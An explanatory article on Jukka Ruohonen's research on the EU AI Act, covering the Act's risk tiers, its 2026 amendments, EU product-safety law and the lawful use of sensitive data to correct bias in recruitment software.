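# Jukka Ruohonen's analyses of the EU AI Act

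## The AI Act and Ruohonen's work on it

Jukka Ruohonen is a software engineering researcher at the University of Southern Denmark. Part of his work examines what the European Union's technology laws require of people who build software. These laws include the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act bans a few AI practices, sets strict duties for a larger group of systems, and sets few or none for the rest. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended parts of it in July 2026 and postponed its most demanding duties before they had begun to apply. Ruohonen's 2024 writing on the Act predates these amendments.

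### Ruohonen and his papers

Jukka Ruohonen is an assistant professor in Sønderborg with nearly eighty peer-reviewed articles, according to his Internet Policy Review author profile. A computer-science bibliography titled *Jukka Ruohonen* lists at least 98 papers from 2015 to 2025, including preprints. He belongs to the Center for Industrial Software at the University of Southern Denmark's Maersk Mc-Kinney Moller Institute. According to the university's supervision record, *Data Protection Software Engineering Techniques*, he supervised the doctoral work of Kalle Hjerppe, a frequent co-author, from 2019 to 2026.

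Most of this output is empirical research on software, much of it on security. The University of Southern Denmark lists among his 2026 publications a study of assertions (built-in checks) in the Linux kernel and another of how vulnerabilities spread between open-source ecosystems. The legal papers belong to requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that establishes what a system must do before anyone builds it. They treat a statute roughly as an engineer treats a client's specification, by separating its provisions into individual demands and asking which technical measure would meet each one. The plainest example is *An Alignment Between the CRA’s Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK®’s Mitigations*, in which Ruohonen, Kang and Ramadan (2025) matched the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital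 elements, against a public catalogue of defences against cyberattacks. With respect to the CRA, they found notable gaps only in data minimisation, data erasure and the coordination of vulnerability reports.

Several other papers bear on the AI Act:

- *A Review of Product Safety Regulations in the European Union* (2021) covers the body of law from which the Act takes its model for high-risk systems.
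- Ruohonen (2024), in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, asks when the developers of a recruitment system may lawfully use sensitive personal data to correct its biases.
- *The Incoherency Risk in the EU's New Cyber Security Policies* (2024) is about whether the EU's recent cyber security policies fit together.
- *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (2025), written with Hjerppe and Eun-Young Kang, compares the CRA's demands with those of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data.
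- Ruohonen, Nielsen and Skórczynski (2025), in *Risks and Compliance with the EU’s Core Cyber Security Legislation*, compare how five cyber security acts frame the notion of risk.

Only the 2024 fairness paper has the AI Act as a main subject, and it discusses the Act alongside the GDPR and the EU's anti-discrimination directives. No title in the bibliography, which runs to November 2025, contains the words "AI Act". The other papers are relevant because they examine laws that the Act borrows from or overlaps with. The reader often has to draw the conclusions about AI because Ruohonen does not.

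### The tiers

The Act defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (as quoted in Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Ruohonen's fairness paper uses the term more narrowly, for automated decision-making based on machine learning.

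The Act's requirements depend mainly on a system's intended use. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) matches the usual four risk tiers to the Act's articles: prohibited practices in Article 5, high-risk systems in Articles 6 to 15, transparency duties in Article 50, and minimal risk for everything else.

**Prohibited practices** include social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring people's emotions at work. The 2026 amendments also banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaches these bans by selling a system that is meant to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards against doing so.

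**High-risk systems** carry most of the Act's substantive duties, and a system can enter this tier by two routes.

Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and if that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. AI inside a medical device is a typical case. The Digital Omnibus narrowed "safety component" to exclude features that only add convenience or improve performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. For products in Section A of Annex I, the Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft, because the sector's own rules are supposed to incorporate its requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

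The second route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Employment includes recruitment and decisions on promotion and dismissal. A provider may conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk and therefore falls outside the tier, but it must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, as a program for ranking job applicants normally would.

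**Transparency duties** apply to certain functions. People who talk to a chatbot must be told that it is a machine, and providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones, so the tiers overlap more than the usual diagrams suggest. For example, a recruitment tool that interviews applicants through a chatbot has to meet both sets of duties.

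**Everything else** is almost unregulated, though Article 4 requires providers and deployers in every tier to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The Omnibus relaxed the original wording, which required them to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

### One recruitment tool, two sets of duties

If a software company sells, under its own brand, a program that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses it to decide whom to interview, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The definition of provider in Article 3(3), which *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes, also covers a company that had someone else write the program, and one that gives it away free. An employer that builds and uses its own ranking program is both provider and deployer. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU that sell there, and to systems whose outputs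 people use in the EU.

The provider has most of the work, and Articles 9 to 15 lay it out. For the ranking program it would go roughly like this:

1. Set up a risk management process that runs for the whole life of the system (Article 9).
2. Check that the training, validation and testing data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for biases that could lead to discrimination (Article 10). This bias check is the central theme of Ruohonen's fairness paper.
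3. Write technical documentation and build in automatic logging (Articles 11 and 12).
4. Give the employer instructions for use, and design the program so that a person can oversee it and override its rankings (Articles 13 and 14).
5. Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security (Article 15).

None of these articles gives a number. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that only high-risk systems have a direct legal obligation of accuracy, yet the word "appropriate" leaves the provider to decide, for instance, whether it is worse to reject a good applicant or put forward a poor one. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) calls the requirements very broad and predicts that programmers will have trouble implementing them. The Act addresses this through harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Whoever follows them is presumed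 to have met the matching legal requirement.

Before selling a system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the legal requirements. The provider of the ranking program does this itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside body to do the assessment. The provider also runs a quality management system, signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the program in the EU database. Once the program is on the market, the provider must keep monitoring it and report serious incidents.

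The employer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor how the program performs, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell its workers' representatives and the affected workers before using such a system at the workplace, and tell applicants that it is using one in decisions about them. A public employer must also assess the program's impact on fundamental rights before using it. When a serious incident occurs, the employer must notify the provider first and then the market surveillance authority. *The Law of Stop* (2026) criticises this order and proposes that both receive the report at the same time. A rejected applicant may be entitled under Article 86 to an explanation of the program's role in the decision, though *AI Act for the Working Programmer* found very little clarity about what that will mean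 for developers.

These roles can change. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants changes the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, the employer then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's obligations. Since the 2026 amendments, the chatbot's original provider must give the employer documentation, information about the system's known limitations, and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

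*Responsible AI in Business* (2026) stresses that the GDPR applies in full throughout. Checking the recruitment tool for ethnic bias may require data on ethnicity, but the GDPR generally forbids processing such data. This conflict drew Ruohonen's attention. The AI Act allows a narrow exception with six conditions.

### The separate chapter on general-purpose models

Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many different systems. Large language models are the standard example. These rules apply to the model regardless of how it is later used. If the recruitment company builds its ranking program on another firm's language model, that firm is responsible for the model and the recruitment company is responsible for the program.

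Article 53 requires providers of such models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Systemic risk, in the Act's sense, is risk on a scale that can affect the whole EU market, and it comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so Article 51 uses a stand-in. It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, that is, single arithmetic steps, in total. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of text).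 On that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the line after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A voluntary code of practice, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe as the main detailed guidance, explains how to comply.

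The Digital Omnibus kept the threshold and these duties but changed who supervises some of the systems built on the models. The Commission's AI Office, which already supervised the models, now also has exclusive competence over most systems made by the model's developer or a firm in the same corporate group. The AI Office would therefore supervise a recruitment tool from a language-model company, while a national authority would normally supervise the same tool from an independent software firm. Ruohonen's 2024 paper is about recruitment systems and does not cover this chapter.

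### When the duties apply

The Omnibus became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the amendments.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
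| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; EU and national governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new prohibitions; marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each country to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing AI |
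| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The legislators postponed them because the harmonised standards were late and many member states had not yet set up the authorities to enforce them. As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to the provider of the ranking program. The provider can already use the exception for using sensitive data to correct bias, which the Omnibus moved to a new Article 4a.

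For some programs the wait may be much longer. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The preamble to the Omnibus extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A ranking program first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale unaltered without a conformity assessment. Only systems intended for use by public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

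## EU product-safety law before the AI Act, 2021

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems follow a procedure that the EU had used for decades on toys, machinery and medical devices. Ruohonen, then at the University of Turku in Finland, surveyed the law behind that procedure in *A Review of Product Safety Regulations in the European Union* (Ruohonen, 2021). The paper appeared in February 2021, two months before the European Commission proposed the Act. The *International Cybersecurity Law Review* published a revised version in June 2022 (Ruohonen, 2022).

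The revisions are light. Ruohonen reworded the passage on administration, added references and kept the figures. He discusses AI in a few sentences of the introduction and one paragraph near the end. He doesn't mention the AI Act or its proposal, although the later version cites a survey of AI safety methods from April 2021, the same month as the proposal.

Ruohonen read the laws and the literature on them and weighed the main arguments in the policy debate, without the fixed search protocol of a systematic review. He added a few statistics from RAPEX, the EU's alert system for dangerous consumer products, now called Safety Gate. He left out food, medicines and workplace hazards. Following the laws, he defined safety as protection from unintentional harm to health, and excluded social and psychological causes. That definition covers a toy that chokes a child, but not a program that unfairly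 rejects job applicants.

### The New Approach

Product safety reached the legislative agenda in the early 1960s, and the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, passed its first safety directives in the early 1970s. Legislators could not keep up with new products by writing technical rules for each one. Under the New Approach, the law instead sets broad safety goals, called essential requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical details. The main model for this approach was an early directive on electrical equipment.

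Product-specific laws followed for toys (1988), machinery (1989), implantable medical devices (1990) and much else. A general product safety directive, passed in 1992 and replaced in 2001, covered consumer products that had no law of their own. A 2008 regulation then strengthened market surveillance, the policing of products already on sale. (Ruohonen numbers it 768/2008, which is a decision from the same year. The regulation is 765/2008.)

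In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, law professors Kaminski and Selbst (2026) trace the core of the AI Act to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's name for this system since its 2008 overhaul. The Act therefore draws mainly on the product-specific laws. Ruohonen spends more time on the general directive, which Regulation (EU) 2023/988, the General Product Safety Regulation, replaced in December 2024.

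### A connected toy, step by step

Suppose a company wants to sell a plush bear with a microphone and an internet connection that answers children's questions.

1. The company works out which laws apply. The toy law does, and the bear's electronics bring in others. Each law sets essential requirements, for instance that the bear must not choke or poison a child in foreseeable use.
2. The company looks for harmonised standards that turn these goals into tests and measurements. Three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write them. The company may ignore them, but it then loses the presumption that the bear complies.
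3. The company carries out a conformity assessment and documents the results. Some laws require an outside body to do it. A toy maker can normally do it alone if harmonised standards cover all the relevant hazards.
4. The company declares that the bear conforms and attaches the CE mark. It can now sell the bear in every member state. As Ruohonen points out, the mark is a declaration of conformity and due diligence, not a certificate.
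5. National authorities check products on the market. If the bear's eyes come off, they can have it withdrawn from shops or recalled from homes, and they alert other countries through Safety Gate. A company that discovers the fault first must report it.

These rules originally had little to do with what a talking toy bear tells a child. The new general product safety regulation goes somewhat further. Its definition of a product, in the consolidated text from the European Union (2026), includes items connected to other items. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *EU adequately updates product safety rules for today's market* (2022), welcomed the new requirement for safety assessments to consider cyber security.

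The AI Act's high-risk duties would probably not cover the bear's conversation, because a chatbot that only entertains is hardly a safety component. The Act would still require that people be told they are talking to a machine. For products whose AI is not high-risk, the Act's Recital 166 names the General Product Safety Regulation as a "safety net". The safety of a talking bear may therefore depend more on that regulation, which replaced the directive Ruohonen reviewed, than on the AI Act's own safety requirements.

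### Alerts, recalls and liability

Ruohonen counted 28,129 alerts in RAPEX up to 19 January 2021. He gives the count's starting year as 2015 in one place and 2005 elsewhere. Only 2005 fits his estimate of roughly two thousand alerts a year since the 2010s, which he considers modest for a market the size of the EU.

Toys, clothing and textiles, motor vehicles, and electrical devices made up about 68% of the alerts. About 34% of the toy alerts involved chemical hazards and 32% involved choking. The large share of toys surprised Ruohonen, who suggests that authorities may check them more vigorously. Hungary filed more alerts than France or the United Kingdom, which he takes as a sign of uneven enforcement rather than more dangerous products in Hungary. China was the source of 78% of the dangerous toys, but he interprets this figure cautiously because most toys are made there.

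Ruohonen searched the alerts for keywords to see what happened to the products. About 35% contained "recall", 33% "withdraw" and only 13% "ban". He concludes that authorities actively use their recall powers, and asks whether they could do more to stop products before sale. A keyword search is a crude measure, and the records do not show whether a company had come forward voluntarily.

The 1985 product liability directive made producers liable without proof of fault, but the injured person still had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, and the producer had several defences. Ruohonen argues that in practice this came close to ordinary negligence law. High-profile cases were rare, recalls remained the main deterrent, and liability for software had made little progress. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026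 and expressly treats software as a product. Kaminski and Selbst note that the AI Act itself gives injured people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority but no right to sue.

### The old problems under the new Act

Ruohonen organizes his criticism around five problems that the Commission identified in its consultation on the general directive. He does not compare any of them with the AI Act, so the comparisons here are inferences.

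Ruohonen's first criticism was inconsistency. Member states implemented the directives differently, and European standards had to pass through national standards before they created a presumption of safety. The AI Act differs on both points. It is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, and its presumption attaches to the harmonised standards themselves. But Ruohonen also complained that complex products have to comply with several laws and standards at once, and the Act adds another law.

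Enforcement varied with each country's money, expertise and reading of the law. This problem largely remains under the Act, because national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The Act may have made it worse, since these authorities now need to understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights as well as product hazards. A critical commentary, Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, reports that the EU's AI offices already struggle to find staff and expects smaller authorities to find it harder still. Ruohonen had suggested considering EU-level administration as a long-term solution, which the Act provides for general-purpose models.

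Market surveillance lacked effective sanctions, and long supply chains made products hard to trace. The AI Act is much tougher on these points, at least on paper. Kaminski and Selbst list maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of annual revenue, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of many other duties. Providers of high-risk systems must keep their technical documentation for ten years, and authorities can demand access to the training data. Still, they call the approach "relatively light-touch" because it leaves most of the initial judgement to the provider and relies on good faith.

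Online marketplaces had made it difficult to identify sellers and even harder to hold them responsible. Ruohonen found 244 alerts since 2018 that mentioned eBay or Amazon. The AI Act has duties for importers and distributors but no separate regime for marketplaces. The EU regulated them in Article 22 of the General Product Safety Regulation instead. BEUC thought this reform did not fully address dangerous products sold through marketplaces.

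Ruohonen discusses AI under the last of the five, new technologies. A 2020 Commission report had proposed to make AI safe through transparency, accountability, unbiased algorithms, fallback mechanisms and human oversight. Ruohonen thought these goals sensible but doubted that anyone could legislate them "with sufficient rigor" while the science of AI safety was immature.

Most of those goals are now legal requirements for high-risk systems, and his doubt has held up fairly well. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the requirements as deliberately open-ended and found that the standards meant to specify them would be difficult to write. The standards were late, which helped delay the high-risk duties. No test for whether a person can effectively oversee a ranking program is as settled as the small-parts test available to toy makers.

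### Fundamental rights as a safety requirement

Ruohonen also questioned whether the EU should mix ethics with safety, which he thought should arguably be guaranteed "regardless of what is seen as right or wrong". The AI Act goes further than the policy he was discussing by requiring providers to control risks to fundamental rights with the same tools as risks to health.

The Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity. This works reasonably well for the toy bear, because engineers can pull on its eyes, estimate how often they will come off and choose a stronger thread. It works less well for a recruitment program that slightly lowers the scores of applicants with career breaks, many of them mothers. Each lost interview may look minor, and a single rejection may not reveal the pattern. It is also unclear how many wrongful rejections would be acceptable. According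 to Kaminski and Selbst, a framework for reducing risk arguably assumes that AI will be adopted and that some harm to rights will remain. The Oxford Law Blogs (2025) make the same point about the Act's test of acceptable "residual risk", which they call "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

Methods for managing risks to fundamental rights are also less mature. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) contrasts them with the more established practice for health and safety, and concludes that regulators will have to learn quickly as they apply the Act. Yet outside assessment is concentrated where that established practice already exists. A provider whose AI is part of a regulated product follows that product's assessment procedure, often with an outside body, while the provider of a recruitment program does its own assessment.

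Lasmar Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, trace such difficulties to the Act's design. They argue that it combines two traditions of EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights, and that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. They organise the argument around three themes from research on law and technology:

- The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than law.
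- The regulatory lens concerns how a legal framework shapes what regulators see. In an earlier working paper, Almada and Petit (2022) wrote instead of "a mismatch between means and ends".
- Institutional path dependence is the pull of existing institutions and habits on new policy. An authority that has spent decades testing toys, for example, may look for the kinds of defect it already knows.

Almada and Petit warn that, in the worst case, the Act could deliver too little of both product safety and rights protection. They propose adjusting the Act and its implementation while still combining the two.

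There is also a good case for the product-safety approach. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, but it can harmonise the rules of its internal market, and product-safety law does this through procedures that companies and authorities already know. Manufacturers usually know their designs best, so it makes sense for them to do the first check. Ruohonen himself reports that the New Approach is generally seen as a success and that standards have produced a high degree of coherence for some products.

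The Act does not have to protect rights by itself. A rejected applicant can still rely on data-protection and anti-discrimination law, while the Act adds checks before the program reaches an employer. Those checks could catch a bias that no individual applicant could see. This defence is convincing only if the provider looks for the bias properly.

### Models without a single purpose

Conformity assessment is harder to apply to general-purpose models because it needs an intended purpose to determine which hazards to test for. According to Kaminski and Selbst, the Act is built around the idea of a system that one party develops and another uses for a particular purpose. A language model that can draft contracts, tutor children and write software does not fit that description.

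The separate chapter on general-purpose AI models came late because the Commission had written its proposal before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, a clear example of the pacing problem. Conformity assessment does not apply to these models, yet Kaminski and Selbst point out that Article 40 still presumes that a model built to harmonised standards is "in conformity".

The Act avoids the problem for models by regulating documentation and, for the most capable models, systemic risk. Whether this works better is uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* argues that conventional risk assessment cannot adequately capture how such models behave in complex social settings and may give regulators false confidence.

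The difficulty returns when someone puts the model into a product. Ruohonen noted in his review that the lines between products and services, and between producers and suppliers, were blurring. If the bear runs on another company's language model, the toy maker is responsible for the toy's safety but may have little control over the model. It can test the stitching once for the whole production run, but the model's answers depend on what each child asks, and an update by the supplier could change them after the bear has been sold.

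## Correcting bias in recruitment systems, 2024

A company can't check whether its ranking program marks down Roma applicants without knowing which applicants are Roma. The GDPR generally forbids processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnicity. Ruohonen's fairness paper of December 2024 starts from the conflict between this rule and the legal expectation that developers check their systems for discrimination involving "exactly those data categories".

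Leaving ethnicity out of the program does not solve the problem. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, the legal scholar van Bekkum (2025) gives an example adapted from an audit of the Dutch student-grant agency. A program uses only students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' house to look for those who falsely claim to live away from home. Each factor looks neutral but could be a proxy (a stand-in) for ethnicity, alone or combined with the others. The agency can find out only by comparing the factors with students' actual ethnicity.

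Ruohonen limits fairness to the absence of discrimination in recruitment and defines bias as a sample that does not represent the larger population. This definition of bias suits his legal question, because the obvious cure for an unrepresentative sample is to collect more personal data. But it leaves out a common case. A 2023 paper by van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, which van Bekkum (2026) reprinted in *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*, describes a personnel department that used to discriminate against women and then trains a program on its old decisions. A program trained on more records of this kind would still learn the same prejudice.

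### Argumentative compliance

Ruohonen calls his method argumentative compliance and takes it from requirements engineering. He uses two patterns of reasoning.

The first is about necessary conditions. The analyst splits a plan into separate measures and asks of each whether it is legally valid. The plan complies only if all of them are:

compliant = valid(measure 1) **and** valid(measure 2) **and** … **and** valid(measure *n*)

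The second pattern, compensating measures, is about whether the developers could have replaced a measure with an alternative. It matters here because the AI Act allows the use of sensitive data only when other data would not work.

This method is better at finding violations than at establishing compliance, because one invalid measure is enough to show a violation, while showing compliance requires checking everything. Ruohonen's findings of compliance therefore depend on large assumptions, for instance that the developers have met all the GDPR's other requirements.

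### The six conditions

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as it stood in 2024, let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Six conditions all had to hold:

- **(a)** Other data, including synthetic (artificially generated) or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- **(b)** The provider technically limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
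- **(c)** The provider controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with duties of confidentiality can see the data.
- **(d)** No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- **(e)** The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- **(f)** The provider's GDPR records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

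Ruohonen discusses (a), (c), (d) and (e) individually, and covers (b) and (f) only by saying that all six must hold.

He adds that the developers need one of the GDPR's ten exceptions to its ban on processing special categories of data. Van Bekkum points out that all processing of personal data, sensitive or not, also needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. In van Bekkum's view, the most plausible basis is the provider's legal obligation, since the AI Act requires it to examine its data for bias.

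### Eight scenarios

Ruohonen's scenarios are hypothetical. In each, ethical software engineers developing a recruitment system try to deal with bias.

| Scenario | What happens | Deciding rule | Ruohonen's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The developers rely on people's consent to use their data | GDPR: consent must be freely given | Probably non-compliant |
| Age and gender | They use data on age and gender | Neither is a special category; a legal obligation can justify the processing | Compliant, if they meet the GDPR's other requirements |
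| Ethnicity | They use ethnicity data in the public interest | Article 10(5) of the AI Act with Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR | Compliant, if all six conditions and the GDPR's other duties are met |
| Other purposes | They later use the data for marketing | Strict necessity; the GDPR's purpose limitation; probably condition (e) | Non-compliant |
| Sharing | They send the data to overseas experts on bias | Condition (d) | Non-compliant |
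| Public data | They collect CVs from personal websites and infer ethnicity from the photographs | GDPR principles of lawfulness and transparency | Possibly non-compliant |
| Synthetic or anonymised data | They collect sensitive data, and someone later shows that other data would have been enough | Condition (a) | Non-compliant |
| Proxies | They collect no sensitive data, but addresses or names reveal ethnicity | Anti-discrimination law; the GDPR's data minimisation | No clear verdict |

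Consent fails because of the imbalance of power between employer and applicant. Applicants may fear that refusing will cost them the job. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered asking rejected applicants after the employer had filled the position, which would remove that fear, but if too many refused, the sample would no longer be representative. Ruohonen's argument fits an employer better than an independent software company, which has no job to withhold. Such a company could perhaps pay volunteers for a test set and obtain valid consent, though the volunteers might differ from real applicants.

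Age and gender are the easiest case. Ruohonen's verdict on them holds, but he gets a detail wrong. He writes that two EU laws address discrimination explicitly and cites two directives from 2000, neither of which covers gender. A separate directive from 2006 covers gender discrimination at work.

Ruohonen considers the ethnicity scenario the most important because it shows a lawful way to use data that the GDPR would otherwise bar developers from using. How much use is allowed depends on the words "strictly necessary". Van Bekkum infers from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice that a provider must define its aim precisely and choose the least intrusive method that works. That will be difficult, because methods for preventing discrimination are immature and the Act never explains how a measured bias relates to unlawful discrimination. Ruohonen assumes that the developers meet all six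 conditions, so he doesn't address the part they would find hardest.

Using the data for other purposes and sharing them are clearer violations. The GDPR has arrangements for sharing, but the AI Act forbids it for these data. The Act does not specify whether "other parties" include a cloud company that only stores the data for the provider. Van Bekkum thinks the provider may still receive data, at least in anonymised form, from a body that collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office.

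The GDPR has an exception for information that people have manifestly made public. Ruohonen doubts that it would protect the developers, because several European authorities fined the face-recognition company Clearview AI for breaching the principles of lawfulness and transparency. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that a single criterion cannot determine ethnic origin, so ethnic labels guessed from photographs may be inaccurate and a poor basis for correcting bias.

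For **synthetic or anonymised data**, Ruohonen imagines academics who publish a paper showing that census data could have corrected the bias in a government agency's system. They could test the provider's own record, required under condition (f), of why other data would not work. However, Van Bekkum notes that public statistics on ethnicity by postcode would probably not have worked for the student-grant program, because they describe the general population rather than students with grants. Job applicants may differ from the general population in the same way. Representative synthetic data have to be made from a sample of real data, so a provider may need the exception to make them.

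Ruohonen has no settled answer for **proxies**, which are variables that correlate with legally protected grounds. Developers could collect data on every ground listed in a country's discrimination law, find which of the program's other variables correlate with it, drop or adjust those variables, and then delete the sensitive data. He thinks this would certainly conflict with the GDPR's ideal of data minimisation. He instead suggests anonymised recruitment, in which applicants leave out details known to cause discrimination, and cites evidence that it reduces discrimination in the early stages of hiring.

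The last suggestion, anonymous applications, is less convincing for software than for human recruiters. A recruiter who cannot see a name may well not know the applicant's ethnicity, but a program can combine hundreds of other variables that correlate with it. Anonymity also removes the data needed to check whether the program has done so.

### Retraining, security and the choice of groups

Condition (e) treats bias correction as a task that ends, but Ruohonen points out that developers often retrain models after launch, when they should already have deleted the sensitive data. The restriction seems deliberate. According to van Bekkum, the legislators wrote "detection and correction" and left out monitoring so that providers would not process sensitive data continuously. Yet *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on the Act's anti-discrimination rules, notes that Article 15(4) requires providers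 to deal with feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after launch. A provider that retrains its ranking program every few months might therefore have to collect ethnicity data again, and justify doing so, each time.

Ruohonen also doubts that developers can keep the data safe, since studies have often found that professional software engineers lack security knowledge. He cites no evidence specific to recruitment software.

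Testing for bias also requires choosing which groups to compare. Member states protect different characteristics. Belgium, Croatia, Finland and France, for example, protect trade union membership, which the EU directives do not. Union membership is also a special category of data under the GDPR. A company selling one program across the EU has to decide whether to test for bias against union members everywhere, only where national law protects them, or not at all.

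Ruohonen complains that fairness research has often compared just two groups, one advantaged and one disadvantaged, although real discrimination can involve several overlapping characteristics. Researchers simplify because the number of combinations grows quickly. The EU directives protect six characteristics: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Even if each had only two values, there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A test set of 1,000 applicants would then contain about 16 people per combination on average, and almost nobody in some. A reliable test would need far more sensitive data, but the GDPR requires the provider to collect as little as possible.

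### Whether the GDPR needed a new exception

Ruohonen writes that the AI Act has "largely addressed" the concern that van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius raised in 2023. Their paper proceeds by elimination through the GDPR's existing exceptions:

- Consent is usually invalid where one side has much more power.
- The exception for employment and social security law requires a specific EU or national law, and they knew of none that allowed audits of AI systems.
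- The exception for legal claims covers actual disputes, so an organisation cannot use it for a precautionary audit.
- The exceptions for substantial public interest and for research also depend on EU or national legislation, which was missing.

They concluded that the GDPR did hinder most organisations that wanted to test their systems, and disagreed with scholars of discrimination law who had treated this obstacle as a myth.

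Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius were more cautious about creating an exception than Ruohonen's brief reference suggests, and found good arguments on both sides. An exception would help organisations check their own systems, and could also help equality bodies and researchers. But Europe's highest courts accept that merely storing personal data can interfere with fundamental rights. Databases also leak, and later owners may put the data to new uses. Their most extreme example is the Dutch population register, which recorded religion and made it easy for the Nazi occupiers to compile lists of Jewish residents.

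The remedy, an exception in the AI Act, was already in the Commission's 2021 draft. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) had pointed out the exception's main weakness, that only providers of high-risk systems could use it.

Ruohonen was right about those providers but, at least in 2024, not about others. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told the dating app Breeze that it may, and must, adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Breeze could not use the exception because dating apps are not high-risk under the AI Act. An employer that had bought a recruitment program and suspected it was biased could not use the exception either.

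Two months after Ruohonen's paper, van Bekkum welcomed the exception as one of the first attempts by any legislator to balance data protection and non-discrimination in this area, but called it "not a silver bullet". The exception applied only to providers and covered only biases in the training, validation and testing data, although discrimination can also come from how the algorithm is designed or used. The Act also does not tell providers which biases to remove. A harmonised standard on managing bias is supposed to help, but Nannini, Smith and colleagues report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that it was still a working draft early that year.

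### The 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and Council moved the exception from Article 10(5) to Article 4a and kept its six conditions almost word for word. They also extended the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, so Breeze could now use it.

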